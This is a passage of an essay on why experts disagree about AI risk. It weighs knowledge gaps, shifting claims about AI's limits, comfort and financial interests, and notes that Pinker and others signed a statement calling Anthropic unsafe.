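Field found that the experts who worried least about AI also knew least about safety concepts. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, but people also seldom study ideas they already find implausible. Most people who reject astrology, for example, couldn't explain what a rising sign is. The safety researchers in the survey knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than their colleagues did, though there were only about ten of them. Only 10% of the people Field contacted took part.

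Sceptics who kept naming things AI couldn't do have a worse problem. Someone who names a new limit each time AI passes the old one would apparently have believed in a limit whatever AI did, so the next limit they name deserves little trust. Alexander makes this charge against Pinker, with some exaggeration. It doesn't apply to the main gradualist argument, which is about diffusion.

The last explanation is comfort. If AI will take decades to change the world, people can keep their careers, savings plans and opinions about what matters. But Narayanan and Kapoor's plans for resilience would require governments to do a good deal. The high-risk view also offers comforts, including a sense of purpose and the company of people who share it. Someone who has spent ten years trying to prevent extinction might have mixed feelings about proof that the danger was small.

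People on both sides have financial interests. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, isn't worried about extinction and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. LeCun could still be right despite his financial interest, as could Amodei despite his in Anthropic.

### Opponents who sign the same statement

Explaining a view by the group its holders belong to works badly when people from opposing groups agree. Alexander complained in September 2026 that Pinker had promoted the idea that people fear AI because they are men, or because they live unconventional lives. Pinker rejected the accusation and said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He had blurred that difference himself in 2023. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* records him saying that people worried about AI shared a "bad epistemic habit" with the rationalists,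 and that the two groups overlapped. The habit, piling one doubtful assumption on another, is fair to criticise, but the overlap in membership is irrelevant.

Still, Robbins noted that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it. On 18 November, five days before Pinker published his long attack on predictions of doom, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) lists Pinker among the signatories, alongside AI safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster.

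The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. People can sign it whether or not they believe the warnings, because the company looks hypocritical if they are false and reckless if they are true.
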